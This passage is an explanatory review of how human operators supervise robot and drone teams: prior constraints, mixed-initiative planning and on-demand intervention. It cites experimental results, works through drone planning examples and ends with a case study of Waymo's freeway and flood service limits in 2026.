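The other 12 missions were a controlled experiment at an outdoor test site in Brisbane. Two expert operators each worked with three or four ground robots, some on tracks and some on legs. They had 30 minutes to find 16 hidden objects, such as ropes, helmets and a dummy survivor. In half of the missions, the operator could redirect or steer the robots at any time. In the other half, the robots explored alone and the operator only confirmed what they found. The experiment did not test on-demand intervention,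 because the robots had no system for deciding when to ask for help with a route.

| Pair of missions | Objects found with operator's guidance | Objects found by robots exploring alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first pair | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second pair | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first pair | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second pair | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 | 16 |

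Robinson and colleagues report totals of 90 and 81 out of 96. The second total seems to include two objects that the operator confirmed just after time ran out, since the individual mission results add up to 79.

Most of the difference comes from a single pair of missions. In the other five pairs, the operator's guidance added only four objects in total. The exception was on Course 2, where an extra obstacle had narrowed a passage and the robots exploring alone covered little new ground after they got stuck. An operator who watched them thought steering one robot past a chair, or giving it a couple of waypoints, would have been enough. A robot that recognised it was stuck and asked for help might have gained most of the benefit with much less supervision.

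Guided teams also covered about 11% more ground. They needed two emergency stops and unguided teams needed three, too few to tell which teams were safer.

Guiding the robots left operators less time to deal with what the robots found. When operators guided the robots, they took 1 minute 43 seconds on average to look at a find, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they did not. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. In a real search, a delay in confirming a survivor could matter more than covering extra ground.

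In their NASA-TLX ratings, the operators reported significantly higher mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort when they could guide the robots than when they only watched. One operator found watching less stressful but more frustrating, because he could see ways to help. These ratings come from only two people, and both guided the robots before watching them, so the mission may have seemed easier the second time because they already knew the course.

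One operator thought four robots were the limit for a half-hour mission on a course of that size. The supervisors in Hardin and Goodrich's study had 200, but these were simulated, and the supervisors could direct groups of them and leave the rest alone. The number of robots one person can manage therefore depends heavily on how much the person tries to control.

### Who assigns the work?

Leaving the planning to a robot saves effort, but people may lose track of what the team is doing. Gombolay and colleagues tested this with 20 people, who each worked with a robot and a human assistant to fetch and build Lego kits. In one group, participants assigned every task. In another, participants chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest. In the third, the robot assigned everything.

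Participants had three minutes to study the schedule before work began. About 200 seconds into the work, the experimenter stopped everyone and asked what each team member was doing and had done. The score was the number of wrong or missing tasks in the answers.

| Who assigned the tasks | Mistakes about current tasks | Mistakes about earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | 1.00 | 3.38 |
| Participant and robot | 0.67 | 6.67 |
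| Robot | 2.13 | 7.88 |

Only two of these differences were statistically significant. When the robot assigned everything, people knew less about current tasks than those who shared the scheduling, and less about earlier tasks than those who did all the scheduling themselves. With about seven people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed other differences.

In the shared version, which Gombolay and colleagues describe as mixed-initiative scheduling, the software fixed the participant's choices and scheduled everything else around them. Those choices worked as constraints set in advance, since the participant and the robot did not revise a draft together. The experiment is modest evidence that people can stay aware of a team's work by setting some constraints and leaving the rest of the plan to a robot.

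It also points to a risk of on-demand intervention. A robot that makes the whole plan and then asks for help may be asking someone who has lost track of the mission. But assigning every task by hand has drawbacks too. In earlier research by the same group, teams worked more efficiently when the robot made the schedule, and people preferred to let it do so.

In another experiment, Gombolay and colleagues varied how much work the robot gave each person. They used "workload" to mean the time people spent on their tasks, not mental effort. The 18 participants each worked under four schedules of about the same length. Some schedules kept the participant about as busy as usual, and others aimed for half as much work. Some gave participants the kind of task they preferred, and others gave them the opposite.

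In an experiment where people built Lego kits with a robot, they rated the robot and the team more highly when they got their preferred tasks, and also when they had more to do. When they got both, they felt more strongly that the team had worked as fast as possible, even though all the schedules took about the same time. This is a reason to doubt that operators will always be happiest with the least work, although building Lego kits is very different from supervising drones, and nobody in the experiment was overloaded.

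### How often should a planner suggest a new plan?

Mixed-initiative software may keep suggesting new plans during a mission, and the operator needs time to consider each one. If judging a plan takes 20 seconds, a suggestion every 30 seconds takes up two-thirds of the operator's time, while one every 2 minutes takes up a sixth.

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) studied how more frequent replanning affects people who supervise a network of unmanned vehicles. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* summarises an earlier experiment in which more frequent prompts led to higher workload and worse performance. Poor performance was associated with a lack of consensus on when to accept a prompt and consider a new plan.

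In the follow-up experiment, operators started with one of three rates and could change it. Most changed it, and they favoured particular intervals whichever rate they had started with. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, by Clare, Maere and Cummings, appears to describe the same experiment and concludes that operators kept their workload moderate by managing how often they switched tasks. These experiments compare different rates of joint planning but don't compare it with another arrangement.

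An operator can also reduce the need for changes by giving the planner better guidance. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, by Clare, Cummings and colleagues, tested this in a simulation with one operator and four vehicles, including drones and an uncrewed boat. The planner proposed schedules, which the operator could accept, reject or modify. The operator could also change the objectives the planner used to compare schedules. One version of the planner used a single objective at a time, while another let the operator select several and gave them equal weight.

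When operators could give the planner several objectives, they changed them less often, had more spare mental capacity and were more aware of the situation. Mission performance did not differ significantly. Both versions combine prior constraints with mixed-initiative planning, because the objectives shape every later schedule and the operator can still edit each schedule. The comparison suggests that more expressive preferences can reduce the work of supervising a planner, even if they do not improve its results.

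Clare and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments on planning before a mission. In one, operators either ranked the criteria for a search algorithm or planned in a more manual way. The results were equally good, but ranking took significantly fewer steps. In the other, six people planned drone missions, and their plans scored best on mission time and target value when they could not change the software's weights. They nevertheless gave the highest ratings to the version that gave them the most control. They had also considered risks that the score left out, so their plans may have been better than the score suggests.

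### When a person takes over a robot

Taking over a robot can help with its task or take it away from that task. Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner (2025), in *Should we get involved?*, simulated both with teams of four to ten robots at a nuclear site. The operator was also simulated. In their model, the chance that a robot fails at a task is

(total radiation dose + task difficulty) / 200

In the "collaboration" condition, the operator takes over a robot to help with its task, which cuts the task's difficulty to a third. For example, a robot with a dose of 20 and a task of difficulty 60 has a 40% chance of failing alone, but a 20% chance with help. In the "intervention" condition, the operator takes the robot away for an unrelated job. The robot's original task then fails, and the software has to assign that task to another robot.

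The table shows the average results for teams with a central planner. Each run included seven requests that the robots could complete.

| Operator's role | Completion time, 4 robots | Completion time, 10 robots | Requests completed, 4 robots | Requests completed, 10 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 274 | 236 | 5.85 | 6.45 |
| Collaboration | 247 | 212 | 6.37 | 6.88 |
| Intervention | 316 | 263 | 3.85 | 6.20 |

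Collaboration shortened completion times by about 10%, and intervention lengthened them by 15% with four robots and 11% with ten. The model's assumptions made the directions of these effects almost inevitable, because the operator always made a task easier when collaborating and always made it fail when intervening. The effect of team size is more informative. When a robot was diverted to another job, a team of four lost two requests on average, but a team of ten lost only a quarter of a request because it had robots to spare.

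Neither condition involved on-demand intervention, because the robots never asked for help. The simulated operator could not become tired or overloaded, so the results provide no evidence about workload.

A real operator and a robot may also disagree about who should be in control. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, studied a robot that could drive itself or let a person steer. In some trials, only the operator could switch modes, while in others, software could also switch if it rated the robot's performance as poor. In simulation, letting both switch improved navigation and performance on a second task, and reduced workload. With a real robot, the operator and the software sometimes competed for control. For instance, software that measures only progress may treat an operator's deliberate slowdown as poor performance.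 The experiments concern driving modes, but a planner that keeps reversing an operator's edits could create the same problem.

### Early, steady and sudden effort

Two arrangements can take the same total effort and still be very different to work with. Suppose an operator gives a team of 15 drones 30 minutes of attention for a one-hour search:

| Arrangement | Attention before takeoff | Attention during the search | New work in the busiest ten minutes |
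|---|---|---|---|
| Prior constraints | 24 minutes | 6 minutes, evenly spread | 1 minute |
| Mixed-initiative planning | None | 30 minutes, evenly spread | 5 minutes |
| On-demand intervention | None | 15 requests of 2 minutes each, all at once when fog comes in | 30 minutes |

With on-demand intervention, the last drone waits 28 minutes for an answer, although the operator does no more work in total. A questionnaire at the end of the mission gives one overall rating, so it doesn't measure when the work arrived. These patterns are typical but don't always hold, since an operator may have to add constraints in a hurry, and requests for help may be few and far apart.

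*Plan or not* counted how often people let the planning robot continue without responding to it in each two-minute period. People responded often at first, less as the mission went on, and more again as time ran out. Some of the early effort may therefore come from learning what a robot can do. In Robinson and colleagues' study, after watching the robots explore alone, operators also said they would step in less in future missions.

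The same operators described sudden peaks in workload. An operator steering one robot by hand could not do anything else, so if two robots needed steering, one had to wait. Operators steered by hand for only about two minutes per mission on average, so total steering time would understate the importance of these peaks. One operator said that "panic" and knowing there was still something left to find could lead him to take the controls.

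Operators may not find quiet periods restful either. Gombolay and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaber and Endsley in which the amount of automation changed over time. People did not feel they had less to do when the automation did more, because they were also monitoring it. An operator who waits for requests may likewise keep checking on the robots, and a count of requests will not include this effort.

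Control over timing also seems to matter. In a study of air traffic controllers that Gombolay and colleagues cite, mental workload depended more on the controllers' ability to prioritise tasks and manage resources than on the tasks' difficulty. Operators who could set their own replanning rate had some of this control. An operator who writes constraints before takeoff has more, if there is time for a process as slow as the one in Singh and colleagues' study.

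### A comparison that is still missing

None of these studies compares prior constraints, mixed-initiative planning and on-demand intervention side by side. Their results cannot be combined into a ranking because the studies use different baselines. Mixed initiative took less management work than adjustable autonomy in Hardin and Goodrich's experiment, and guiding robots took more effort than watching them in Robinson and colleagues' missions. These findings are compatible, but neither shows whether joint planning takes more effort than answering a robot's questions.

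On-demand intervention is the hardest to judge from these experiments, because the robot in *Plan or not* prompted its partner after every action, and Robinson and colleagues' robots did not call for help when stuck. Studies of robots that do choose when to ask, such as KnowNo, have mostly just counted the requests.

A fair test would compare all three arrangements using the same people, robots and missions, with equally good displays. It would count the time people spend writing constraints before the mission and record their attention minute by minute. It would also need enough robots for requests to overlap, because on-demand intervention looks easier than it is when the operator is always free to answer.

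## Which arrangement copes best when the situation changes?

Constraints set in advance work best for changes the operator foresaw, because the robot can respond at once without a radio link. Mixed-initiative planning is better for unforeseen ones, if the operator is available and there is time to revise the plan. On-demand intervention takes less of the operator's attention, but it works only if the robot notices the change and gets an answer in time.

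### How prior constraints fail

If the operator of the hiker search sets limits in the morning and the situation changes by the afternoon, the limits can fail in several ways, most of them without warning.

| Problem with the constraints | Example | What the planner returns |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated | The airport has reopened some airspace, but the drones still fly around it | A valid plan |
| In conflict | The airport closes more airspace, so a drone can no longer search both its areas and keep its battery reserve | No plan |
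| Too restrictive | The wind rises above the limit for flying, so every drone stays on the ground | A valid plan |
| Incomplete | A rescue helicopter arrives, and no rule tells the drones to keep away from it | A valid plan |

A plan can satisfy every no-fly rule by keeping the drone on the ground, so the software can alert the operator when the best valid plan achieves very little.

Outdated constraints are easier to catch if the operator records how long each one should last. If the airport expects to reopen its airspace at 14:00, the software can prompt the operator then to check whether the rule still applies. The software should keep a safety rule in force until someone confirms the change, but it could let a preference expire by itself.

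A situation the rules omit is the hardest to catch, because the software has no rule to check. Either the operator has to notice the helicopter, or the drone has to detect that something unusual is happening.

### Finding the constraints that conflict

When constraints conflict, the operator needs to know which ones are responsible. Suppose a drone can fly for 40 minutes on a full battery, and the operator has set six constraints:

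- stay out of closed airspace
- land with at least 8 minutes of battery left
- search the valley for 10 minutes
- search the ridge for 10 minutes
- search the valley before the ridge
- stay below 120 metres

The valley and the ridge are each 4 minutes from base and 2 minutes from each other. The whole flight takes 4 + 10 + 2 + 10 + 4 = 30 minutes, and the drone has 32 minutes available. Then the airport closes more airspace, and a detour lengthens each trip to or from base to 7 minutes. The flight would now take 36 minutes, so no plan meets all six constraints.

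To find which constraints conflict, the software can leave one out and run the planner again. If there is still no plan, it discards that constraint, because the others conflict without it. If a plan appears, it puts the constraint back. Either way, it then tests the next one.

| Constraint left out | Shortest flight | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height limit | 36 minutes | 32 minutes | No plan, so discard it |
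| Valley before ridge | 36 minutes | 32 minutes | No plan, so discard it |
| Closed airspace | 30 minutes | 32 minutes | Plan found, so put it back |
| Battery reserve | 36 minutes | 40 minutes | Plan found, so put it back |
| Valley search | 24 minutes | 32 minutes | Plan found, so put it back |
| Ridge search | 24 minutes | 32 minutes | Plan found, so put it back |

Four constraints remain, and relaxing any one of them far enough would solve the problem. The operator can ignore the other two.

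This method always finds a *minimal* set, meaning that removing any constraint from it ends the conflict. The four constraints here are also the smallest conflicting set. If there had been several separate conflicts, the method might have found a larger set first, depending on the order of the tests. To be certain of finding the smallest, the software can test single constraints, then pairs, then larger combinations, as Crosscheck does for the Perseverance rover. This takes at most 63 tests for six constraints, but can take more than a million for 20.

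Even the quicker method can be slow, because each test requires solving a planning problem. In one of Singh and colleagues' missions, the planner took more than 5 minutes on average, so six tests would take more than half an hour.

### Offering a constraint to relax

The software can also suggest which constraint to relax and by how much. If rᵢ is the amount by which it relaxes constraint i, and wᵢ is the penalty for each unit, it looks for a workable plan that minimises

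w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

For a hard constraint, r is always 0. The drone is 4 minutes short, and the operator has given these penalties:

| Possible change | Penalty per minute | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Search the ridge for 6 minutes instead of 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Search the valley for 6 minutes instead of 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Land with 4 minutes of battery left instead of 8 | 10 | 40 |

The software would suggest shortening the ridge search. The operator could accept, choose another change, or send a second drone to the ridge, an option the software had not evaluated. MAPGEN's operators wanted this kind of help.

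The software should not offer to fly through the closed airspace, because only the airport can reopen it. Recording who set each constraint helps the software send questions about it to someone with the authority to answer them.

### The same change under each arrangement

Suppose the airport announces the closure just after the drone takes off, and the drone hovers until it has a new plan. Each minute of hovering leaves one less minute of battery for searching the ridge.

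| Arrangement | Delay | Time left to search the ridge | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prior rule to shorten the ridge search if the battery is short | None | 6 minutes | News of the closure and a rule that covers it |
| Mixed-initiative planning, where the operator takes 2 minutes to approve a repaired plan | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | An operator who is watching and a link that can carry plans and edits |
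| On-demand intervention, with a 4-minute wait and a 2-minute answer | 6 minutes | None | A drone that detects the conflict, a short message each way and an operator who becomes free in time |

When the drone requests help deciding how to use its remaining battery, the operator can still save part of the ridge search. But the drone keeps using battery while it waits, and by the time the answer arrives, it has too little left to search any more of the ridge.

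The drone can avoid this loss by starting on the steps shared by every possible answer. All three changes the software could offer begin with the 7-minute flight to the valley and at least 6 minutes of searching there, so the drone can do useful work for 13 minutes while the operator decides.

The quickest response may not be the best. The rule set in advance shortens the ridge search even if another drone could have done it. An operator who answers a question about battery life may not think to mention that someone has just seen the hikers elsewhere. Mixed-initiative planning gives the operator more chance to use such information, because the whole plan is open to change.

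If the closure affects ten drones, the operator can update a shared map of closed airspace or edit the team's plan instead of answering ten questions. But a drone without a radio link when the closure is announced has only its earlier constraints, which do not include the newly closed airspace.

### When should a robot propose a new plan?

Someone has to decide when a change is large enough to justify a new plan. Shaikh and Goodrich (2018), in *When does a human replan?*, describe four events, or *triggers*, that can start this process. Their robot has to cross a map with obstacles and moving enemies. The operator chooses a balance between aims such as speed and stealth, and the robot picks a matching route. As it travels, its planner keeps working out alternatives, each in under 2 seconds. The triggers are:

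- **Fixed intervals:** The robot asks about the route every so many seconds.
- **Drift from intent:** Conditions have changed so much that the current route no longer has the balance the operator chose.
- **A different kind of route:** The planner has found a route that passes an obstacle on the other side, so that no gradual bending of the old route would produce it.
- **The operator's command:** The operator pauses the robot and puts it on a new route.

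The operator sees both routes after any prompt from the robot and chooses whether to stay or switch. Shaikh and Goodrich planned to space out the prompts about drift and different routes so that they wouldn't irritate people.

The software measures drift by comparing two lists of numbers. One list, h, holds the weights that the operator gave to the aims. The other, o, holds the route's scores on the same aims, where higher is better. Their *cosine similarity* is

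similarity = (h · o) / (|h| |o|)

The similarity equals 1 when the scores are in the same proportions as the weights. Suppose the operator weights speed and stealth equally, at 0.5 each, and the route scores 0.6 on both, so the similarity is 1. If an enemy moves closer and the stealth score drops to 0.2, the similarity falls to 0.89. With a threshold of 0.95, the robot would then suggest a new route.

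This measure depends only on proportions. If both scores fell from 0.6 to 0.1, the similarity would still be 1 and the robot would not raise the alarm, although the route had become much worse. A designer would need a separate check to detect such a drop.

Shaikh and Goodrich, in *Intent-based Robotic Path-Replanning*, later tested the three triggers that come from the robot. They showed 50 online participants three still images for each trigger. Participants rated, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), how satisfied they were that the robot had asked at that moment and how likely they were to recommend the new route.

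| Trigger | Satisfaction with being asked | Recommendation to switch | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | 2.93 | 2.82 | 2.87 |
| Drift from intent | 2.07 | 1.95 | 2.01 |
| A different kind of route | 1.86 | 1.77 | 1.81 |

People preferred both event-based triggers to fixed intervals, and the difference in satisfaction was statistically significant. The two event-based triggers did not differ significantly from each other. The published average for drift is 1.82, but the paper's individual ratings average 2.01. The preference holds with either figure.

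People seem to have judged a prompt largely by what it offered. For eight of the nine images, those who were happier to be asked were significantly more likely to recommend the new route. Fixed-interval prompts can come at a good moment, but only by chance. One of the three came when people favoured switching, and its satisfaction rating was 2.04, about as good as the average for drift. The other two rated worse, at 3.42 and 3.32.

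The study used three images per trigger, so the results may depend on which images the researchers picked. The participants also had no mission to run, so the prompts did not interrupt anything. The study did not test the operator's own command, which matters most when the operator learns of a change that the robot's sensors cannot detect.

### Permission and consultation

An operator can also decide before the mission which events should prompt the robot to ask a question. Karen Myers and David Morley developed such a design in *Human Directability of Agents* (2001), for software agents that gather information under a human supervisor. The supervisor can set two kinds of requirement. Under a *permission requirement*, the agent chooses an action but needs approval before carrying it out. Under a *consultation requirement*, the agent leaves a certain kind of decision to the supervisor.

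In the hiker search, the operator might require permission before a drone leaves an area it has not finished searching. The drone would propose leaving, and the operator would approve or refuse. The operator might also require consultation on where to search after a clue turns up. The drone would then present the possible areas, and the operator would pick one.

These requirements are constraints set in advance that lead to on-demand intervention. They help even when the robot is overconfident, because a drone that wrongly concludes an area is empty must still request permission before it leaves. They also let the operator adjust supervision during a mission, for example by dropping the permission requirement once the drones have proved reliable.

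The operator still has to foresee which decisions will matter, and each permission requirement adds requests to the queue. In the earlier example, ten drones sent 20 requests an hour to an operator who could answer 30. If a new requirement makes each drone send one more request an hour, the total reaches 30 and the operator has no spare time. The drones also need a fallback in case permission never comes. Carrying on with the current area is reasonable if the drone has enough battery, but a drone that needs permission to turn back could run out of power.

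### Choosing how much to prescribe

In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman propose *delegation interfaces*, which let an operator instruct software much as a manager would instruct a capable employee. The operator can set a goal and leave the rest to the software, prescribe a full or partial plan, rule out particular actions, or explain what to value when there is a choice. They model this on a sports team's playbook, in which a short name stands for a complicated play that everyone knows, and the captain can adjust the details.

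With such an interface, the operator of the hiker search could give the same task at several levels of detail:

| Instruction | What the planner decides | Effect of a closure on the usual route |
|---|---|---|
| "Search the valley" | Which drones to use, their routes and the order of the search | The planner finds another route |
| "Search the valley with drones 1 and 2, south end first" | The routes | The planner finds another route, if both drones have enough battery |
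| A list of exact waypoints | Very little | The instruction fails if a waypoint or a leg between waypoints is in the closed airspace |

A loose instruction still works after more kinds of change because the planner has more ways to satisfy it. But, as with a declarative constraint, the operator has less idea of what the drones will do. Miller and Parasuraman describe this as a trade-off between workload and unpredictability. An operator who wants fewer surprises has to put more effort into instructions.

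Experiments with simulated robots support the case for letting people choose how to direct them. In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Robots* (2005), Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues had people supervise up to eight robots in games of capture the flag. The interface let people call up automated plays, set waypoints by hand, or do both. It raised the success rate and shortened missions when people could not predict whether their opponent would attack or defend. In a second experiment, people performed best when they could use both plays and waypoints, although they reported a slightly higher workload. Because the opponent's behaviour varied, this is more direct evidence about coping with change than most studies offer. However, the games were simple, and people could redirect their robots at any moment.

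### Turning a correction into a rule

An operator who corrects a robot usually wants the correction to apply next time too. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (Brameld, Castro and colleagues, 2024) describes software that turns corrections into standing rules about goals. It extends ActorSim, a goal-reasoning toolkit from the US Naval Research Laboratory. Previously, programmers had to write ActorSim's goal rules in Java and foresee every strategy it would need.

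A *ripple-down rule* starts with a default and gains exceptions as people find mistakes. After two corrections, the drones' rule might be:

- Search the most likely area.
  - Except if there is fog over that area: search the next most likely one.
    - Except if a hiker's phone signal comes from the fog: search there anyway.

In the system that Brameld and colleagues built, a trainer watches a simulated city after an earthquake, where software assigns goals to fire crews, ambulances and police. A correction has four steps:

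1. The trainer pauses the simulation. If the mistake happened earlier, the trainer can rewind to that moment.
2. The trainer selects the person, building or road concerned and gives it the right goal, such as digging out someone who is buried.
3. The software shows the new case beside an old one that the existing rule handled correctly, and the trainer picks the differences that matter.
4. The software adds an exception with those differences as its conditions, and stores the new case for future comparisons.

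The old rule still applies wherever the exception does not, so the trainer does not have to rewrite anything. The trainer also compares goals two at a time to build a separate set of rules that determines which goals are more urgent.

Brameld and colleagues began with rules for a small test city that had three emergency crews, then loaded them into a simulation of Kobe with 90 crews and 200 civilians. The first rules cleared a blocked road only when a crew asked, so the trainer added one for roads where a civilian was trapped. The combined rules then ran on a map of Montreal without further changes, producing 1,380 goals in 270 time steps. Brameld and colleagues estimate that ActorSim can now handle at least ten times as many goals as before.

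The Montreal run is encouraging because a correction is more valuable if it carries over to a new place. But the three cities had the same kinds of emergency, so the run is weaker evidence about new kinds of change. It was also a software demonstration, and a busy operator might not manage the corrections as well as a trainer who can stop the clock.

A correction can go wrong at the third step. Suppose an operator moves a drone off the ridge at 10:00 because of fog. The case differs from earlier ones in the weather, the place and the time of day. If the operator marks the place as the reason, the new rule will keep drones off the ridge in clear weather too. The planner can still produce valid plans under this outdated constraint, so nobody may notice the problem until the hikers turn out to be on the ridge.

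### Waymo's freeway and flood limits

In November 2026, Waymo had to impose much broader limits after its cars handled some situations badly. Unlike the December 2025 power cut, these cases did not begin with a surge of requests for help.

The freeway problem had appeared by May, when Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo had suspended freeway rides across the United States while it updated its software for construction zones. Waymo began restoring the rides in late July, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. But cars continued to enter closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

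On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every other market the same day. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The state was concerned because workers and equipment were present when the cars drove in.

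Rivers reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they could enter closed freeway lanes, and that keeping them off freeways was the only remedy so far. This ban also keeps cars out of open lanes, but it works even while the fault remains, because a car can tell whether it is on a freeway much more reliably than whether a lane is closed. A narrower rule against entering closed lanes would fail if the car did not recognise the closure, and nothing would prompt it to request help. A second recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had already corrected with software.

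Flooding led to a limit on the whole service. During a storm on 18 November, a Waymo car in San Francisco stopped in front of water that was gushing from manholes. It blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). The car was right not to drive into the water, but a rule about flood water also has to cover where the car should wait.

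Waymo had already reduced its fleet ahead of the storm when it suspended its Bay Area service at about 11:00, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The service was still suspended at 15:00. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the following week Waymo stopped its Bay Area cars before the bad weather arrived, starting at 4:00 on 23 November, because heavy rain and exceptionally high tides were forecast.

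The limits had very different costs in service:

| Limit | Service lost | Service that continued |
|---|---|---|
| No freeways, from 11 November | Freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin | Rides on city streets in all markets |
| Flood suspension on 18 November | All Bay Area rides for at least four hours | Rides elsewhere |
| Storm suspension from 23 November | All Bay Area rides in the week of the Thanksgiving holiday, from Monday morning until Waymo lifted the suspension | Rides elsewhere |

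Waymo operated in 13 places, including the five that lost freeway rides (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Sataua reports that the company still provided more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The news reports do not say how many freeway trips were lost, and some passengers will have taken a slower route instead of cancelling. The storm suspension removed every ride in the area, but fewer people would have wanted one because city officials had already asked them to avoid nonessential travel.

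A broad limit also needs a condition for lifting it. Waymo restored freeway rides after the May suspension, but the same kind of incident recurred within months. California's ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Meanwhile, Waymo is testing its cars on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel to take over if a car fails to recognise a closed lane.
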